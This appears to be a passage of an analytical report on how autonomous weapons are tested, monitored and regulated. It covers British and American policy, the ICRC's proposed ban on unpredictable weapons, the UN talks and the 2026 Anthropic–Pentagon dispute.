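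Pan and colleagues recommend that such a document also list the events that would make its evidence out of date, such as a new model or a new source of data. A retesting rule based on that list would be more precise than one that relies on the word "substantially".

Setting out an argument as a safety case does not make it sound. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard, although it had a recent safety case. In his official review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Its writers had missed the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft, largely because they assumed that a type with decades of service was safe anyway. A safety case works when independent staff have time to read it and try to find what is wrong with it.

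### Monitoring after deployment

Use in war is the only test with the real enemy, crews and weather. If a force launches 1,000 drones a month and one in 1,000 attacks the wrong thing, it will have about one such attack a month to learn from. This provides evidence faster than any test range, but each failure harms people outside the test programme.

The force also has to notice the failure. A drone that attacks a harvester beyond radio range destroys its own records, and the army that launched it may count the harvester as a tank. Recorders can also fail, as the Patriot battalion's did in 2003. Pan and colleagues add that incident reports give a failure rate only if someone has also counted how often the weapon was used. A list of ten wrong attacks would look the same whether there had been 100 launches or 100,000.

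US practice falls short of the directive's call for monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the auditors surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which partly excuses this. The Senate's draft law would create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses would be the most valuable entries because they are more common than wrong attacks and involve no deaths.

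### Britain's JSP 936

Britain's closest equivalent is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, from office software to weapons, while the American directive covers weapons with autonomous functions, whether or not they use AI. A missile battery run by simple fixed rules clearly falls under the American directive but might fall outside JSP 936. The Patriot losses suggest that it is better to cover such systems.

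JSP 936, the British policy on military AI, requires defence organisations to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI and to assess ethical as well as technical risks. British safety rules already require a safety case, in which a project team argues that its system is safe enough. The American directive instead gives senior officials a list of points to verify. British officials know that a safety case can be wrong, because the one for the Nimrod aircraft missed serious hazards before a fatal crash in 2006. Neither JSP 936 nor the American directive sets a maximum failure rate or a minimum number of trials.

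British policy rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The American directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and permits weapons that choose their own targets if they pass review. The British wording could make testing easier if it means that a person can stop a wrong attack. But it could also mean only that someone chose the area and the time, and then the weapon would need the same 3,000 test launches.

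## The proposal to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons

The American directive and JSP 936 leave each government to judge its own weapons. In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, called instead for international rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict well enough. Governments have argued about such rules at the United Nations ever since, and in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years.

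### What the Red Cross proposed

The ICRC (2021) proposes banning autonomous weapons whose design or use means that their "effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". It also proposes banning autonomous weapons that attack people. It would restrict all others by type of target and by the duration, area and scale of their use. These weapons could be used only in suitable situations, such as places without civilians, and only with supervisors who can step in and switch them off in time.

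ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* gives indiscriminate effects as a main reason for the first ban. An ICRC speaker quoted in SafeGround (2025) asked how anyone could assess the risks of using a weapon "without knowing exactly what it's going to hit". The speaker said every autonomous weapon has some of this unpredictability, so the scope of the ban depends heavily on how "sufficiently" is interpreted.

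By March 2026, the ICRC had widened its wording to call for a ban on weapons whose "functioning and effects" people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain (ICRC, 2026). Adding "functioning" could rule out some weapons with learned components that the 2021 wording would probably allow. For example, nobody can fully explain how a large neural network tells a warship from a freighter, but the effects of using a weapon that relies on one may be easy to predict in a stretch of sea without civilian ships.

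### Why limits make reliability easier to show

Each limit reduces the number of situations in which the weapon has to work. In the earlier testing example, ten conditions with three levels each made 59,049 combinations. If the rules of use allow only daylight, open ground, dry weather, short range and one type of vehicle, five of the ten conditions have a single level, and 243 combinations remain (3^5). At ten launches a day, testers could try each combination once in less than a month instead of 16 years.

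Limits on use let testers make test launches resemble the permitted uses far more closely than they could make them resemble war in general. But the limits do not change the number of launches needed to show a given failure rate. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 still takes about 3,000 launches without a failure.

Limits also reduce the number of mistakes a flawed weapon has the chance to make. Let d be the number of harmless objects per square kilometre that the weapon would take for targets, scattered at random. The chance that a weapon searching an area A comes across at least one of them is

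1 − e^(−dA)

With one such object per 50 square kilometres, a search of 100 square kilometres has an 86 per cent chance of finding at least one. With the same software, a search of 5 square kilometres has about a 10 per cent chance.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) compares two weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, so its crew has to fire it at a known or likely radar. The Israeli Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, over thirty times as long. If both had the same flaw and warhead, the Harpy would be more likely to find and hit the wrong target.

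### The United Nations talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains. In 2023 the treaty's expert group agreed that states should, where necessary, limit the targets of autonomous weapons and the duration, area and scale of their use. These limits are close to the ICRC's, but the group did not adopt the ban on unpredictable weapons. The group finished its report in September 2026.

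Before the treaty's review conference that November, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. InfoCom, a Greek news site, reports that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure.

The result was a compromise that, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Accounts of this mandate do not mention predictability. The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable weapons. It pointed out that in October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee's resolution calling for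 negotiations.

A government can oppose a binding treaty and still accept a predictability requirement. Many countries that want binding rules, including Austria, support the ICRC's combination of bans and limits. The United States does not want a binding treaty, but the draft articles it submitted with several allies in 2023 required that users be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects as far as existing law demands. The United States therefore accepts a form of the predictability test but wants to apply it itself. Russia has long argued that existing law is enough. Ukraine, which depends heavily on drones, was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, which cites the Guardian.

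Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for a treaty outside the convention, where no state could veto it. States negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines this way. The United States and Russia never joined it, and five countries that border Russia have since left. A ban on unpredictable weapons could likewise end up binding mostly countries that were not planning to build them.

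### One error repeated across many attacks

Scharre bases his case for caution on what he calls damage potential, the harm a system can do before a person can correct it. A person who approves each attack may not prevent the first mistake but can refuse to approve a second. An autonomous aircraft with several missiles could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out, and every other aircraft with the same software would have the same flaw.

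Scharre gives an example from ordinary software. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line. Pilots were aboard and no weapon chose a target, but all eight aircraft failed at once, from a foreseeable cause that testing had missed.

Scharre argues that people make more varied mistakes than autonomous weapons do. Suppose a force makes 1,000 attacks a day and on average 1 in 100 is wrong. If 1,000 operators make their mistakes independently, there are about ten wrong attacks a day and almost never more than 25. If 1,000 identical weapons share a flaw that a certain kind of haze triggers on one day in 100, there are no wrong attacks on 99 days and 1,000 on the other. The average is the same, but an army or a city might not recover from 1,000 wrong attacks in one day.

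People vary less than this when they share training and look at the same display. But the Patriot crews in 2003 still differed somewhat despite their shared training. The officers of Alpha Battery held fire, which probably saved an aircraft.

A supervisor also needs time to work out what is wrong. Scharre describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a pressure valve stuck open and its indicator light failed. Trained operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open valve. The ICRC's requirement of timely intervention would be hard to meet with any weapon that acts in seconds, even over a perfect radio link.

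### Wood's reply

In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood objects to calling a weapon unreliable without saying who will use it, for what and where. For example, a marine who clears sand from a rifle in the desert may get better results than a novice with the same rifle in a laboratory. Wood also considers missiles that home in on the strongest radio source they detect and cannot tell a civilian transmitter from a military one. If a force fires one into an area that contains both and it hits the civilian one, he blames the users, because the missile did what they should have expected.

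The Patriot losses support his view, because the same software would have been safe to trust in a different war. That view also creates a problem for exporters, because a weapon that one army has tested and can use responsibly may be unreliable for the next buyer.

But Wood's remedy requires an institution that knows when its weapon will fail. Institutions know this about radio-seeking missiles but, as Wood and Rebera later conceded, may not know it about an opaque recogniser. An enemy can also change the conditions after the institution has chosen where to use the weapon.

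He also does not refute Scharre's argument. An institution can be a shared cause of failure, since one headquarters that misjudges the conditions may send in the whole fleet. His argument counts more against a ban on all autonomous weapons than against the ICRC's proposal, which already covers both a weapon's design and how people use it.

### Is human error the right comparison?

Soldiers also attack the wrong targets, sometimes deliberately. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* takes up the roboticist Ronald Arkin's argument that people are "notoriously unreliable" and commit war crimes frighteningly often. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter by the US National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), adds that better target recognition could reduce misidentification, which it calls the leading cause of inadvertent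 attacks. Even *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a critical reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller's work on autonomous weapons, credits him with treating soldiers as flawed people.

Wood would compare people using autonomous weapons with people using conventional ones. This is better than simply comparing people with machines because it matches the choice a commander faces. An autonomous weapon that sometimes fails could still spare civilians if the alternative were unguided artillery.

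An average error rate is still not enough for this comparison, because it leaves out the possibility that every weapon fails on the same day, and it leaves out how often a force attacks. Suppose crews with conventional weapons attack 100 targets a month and get 2 wrong. An autonomous weapon halves the error rate, but it is so cheap that the force makes 1,000 attacks a month and gets 10 wrong. Whether that is worse depends on what the extra attacks achieved and what the force would otherwise have done, which test reports don't cover.

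### Strict testing instead of a ban

Missy Cummings, the former Navy aviator who called recognition software brittle, wants rigorous testing rather than an outright ban. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026), her paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, examines self-driving car crashes in California in 2023.

| Type of crash | Share | Did developers anticipate it? |
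|---|---|---|
| Car probably braked for something that was not there | 50% | No |
| Car mishandled another road user's unexpected action | 33% | No |
| Car failed to detect something | 10% | Yes |
| Car planned badly | 7% | Yes |

Five in six crashes were thus of types that developers learned about only after putting cars on real roads. In one of them, a car struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The car had no sensor underneath, lost track of her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cummings concludes that simulation alone will not reveal such failures in weapons, and she wants countries to share physical test ranges. She thinks people cannot supervise weapons that move so fast, so they should certify the weapons beforehand.

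Her evidence on road crashes is stronger than her evidence on generative AI, which includes a poor result from GPT-4, a model now several generations old. She argues against a ban because the same AI also runs home devices and plans aircraft routes. This would be a good objection to banning the software, but the ICRC wants to ban certain weapons. The chemical weapons treaty similarly bans weapons without ending the chemical industry.

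A strict enough test would effectively ban any weapon that failed it. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, an essay that favours such tests, predicts that many machine-learned designs would fail, and possibly all of them for a time. It also predicts that armies and manufacturers will press for lower standards. A treaty would make standards harder to lower by binding governments to one they could not relax alone.

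### Can predictability serve as a legal threshold?

Scharre regards "unpredictable" as an inexact word for a complex weapon, because the weapon may behave predictably in most conditions but nobody can check all of them. When the ICRC published its proposal, he told Defense One (2021) that the debate would turn to what such terms mean.

One way to measure predictability would be to ask a trained crew before each test launch what the weapon will do, then count the share of failures they foresaw. Counting all correct forecasts would be misleading, because the crew of a munition that fails once in 1,000 launches can forecast success every time and be right 99.9 per cent of the time without foreseeing a single failure.

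To show with 95 per cent confidence that a crew foresees at least nine in ten of a weapon's failures, testers need 29 failures in a row that the crew foresaw. A munition that fails one time in five, always in fog, would produce that many in about 145 launches, while one that fails once in 1,000 would need about 29,000. The more reliable a weapon is, the harder it is to prove that its remaining failures are predictable. Testers can provoke failures with smoke, decoys and jammers, but they then learn only about the kinds of failure they thought to provoke.

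A numerical threshold therefore looks impractical for the weapons that most need one. A legal rule can work without a number, as the existing ban on attacks that cause "excessive" civilian harm does. A treaty could require governments to document the conditions they tested, the failures they know of, the limits they set and the changes that would require new tests. If a weapon's makers could not provide this information, the weapon would count as too unpredictable to use. This rule would catch careless developers, but a weapon could still have a flaw that careful developers had missed.

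A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons would be harder to enforce than the ban on blinding lasers, which the ICRC cites as a precedent. Inspectors can examine what a laser was built to do, but they cannot tell by looking at a drone whether it is unpredictable, and its owner can change the software after they leave.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier that makes the Claude AI models, refused to let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* on 26 February that frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models, were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that such weapons might one day be critical for defence, and said the Pentagon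 had not accepted an offer of joint research to make the models more reliable. In an interview broadcast by WBUR (2026), he spoke of a "basic unpredictability" that nobody had solved.

The Pentagon replied mainly that a company should not decide how the military uses its models. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate "without human involvement", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways*. But it wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said in CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud* that law and policy already barred the uses Anthropic feared, and that "at some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing."

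That assurance is weaker than it sounds. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a commander's decision to launch can be enough human involvement under Directive 3000.09.

Michael made a better argument in March with two examples, reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He imagined having 90 seconds to stop a hypersonic missile in space, and a laser that shoots down drones over a base where soldiers are asleep. Both weapons attack objects, and the first works far from any civilian, so they fit the ICRC's limits fairly well, apart from the demand for timely supervision. He said Anthropic had offered exceptions for cases like these, but that he could not foresee every use for the next 20 years. That is a reasonable complaint about a contract, but it is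 also a reason for caution, since nobody can test a weapon for unforeseen uses.

Neither side supported its position with test results. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model in an autonomous weapon, so the argument was about future weapons. We can infer little from it about the small recognition networks in today's drones.

The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which cut off its defence work, and the company sued. In September an appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), although a California court had found a parallel measure unlawful. Anthropic asked for a rehearing, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The appeals court considered whether the company was allowed to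 restrict its software, but did not decide whether the software could choose targets reliably.

### When jamming cuts the link

The ICRC's limits do not all depend on the radio link, so jamming affects them differently.

| Limit | What enforces it in flight | What an enemy can do |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | The recogniser and a list of labels | Use decoys or disguise |
| Area | Navigation | Spoof the position |
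| Duration | A clock, or the supply of fuel | Very little |
| Scale | The number of weapons launched | Nothing |
| Supervision | The radio link | Jam it |

Limited fuel or battery power can also back up the limit on area. A drone that flies at 25 metres per second and has 20 minutes of battery power cannot go further than 30 kilometres in still air, even if a spoofer gives it a false position. This protection is useless for a weapon that has to fly 1,000 kilometres to a port.

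Supervision is the limit most likely to fail in a war. A rule that a weapon must not attack without a link to its operator would keep people in control, but it would also let an enemy stop the attack by jamming the link. If jamming cut off 70 of 100 drones, a force that followed the rule would have 30 left. If that force was losing, it would be under great pressure to make a small software change and use the other 70. Letting a drone finish an attack on a target its operator has already marked would avoid part of the problem, if the operator could see the target before the link failed.

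Wood suggests that some missions need no supervision in flight, such as a machine clearing an enemy trench within a fixed area and a short time. An army may shell the trench without a separate decision about each shell, so he thinks the machine arguably needs no separate decision about each attack. The comparison holds only if the machine stays in the trench, which depends on its navigation. The ICRC would forbid this use in any case, because the machine attacks people, and some of them may be trying to surrender. Wood's reasoning works better for a weapon that attacks only tanks in an area without civilians.

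Scharre worries that an autonomous aircraft patrolling during a crisis could start the fighting by attacking a target that would be lawful in war. Jamming creates a similar danger at the end of a war. An aircraft that has lost its link cannot receive notice of a ceasefire and may still be searching for targets hours after one begins. With a 20-minute limit, some attacks could still follow the ceasefire, but they would end within 20 minutes of the last launch.
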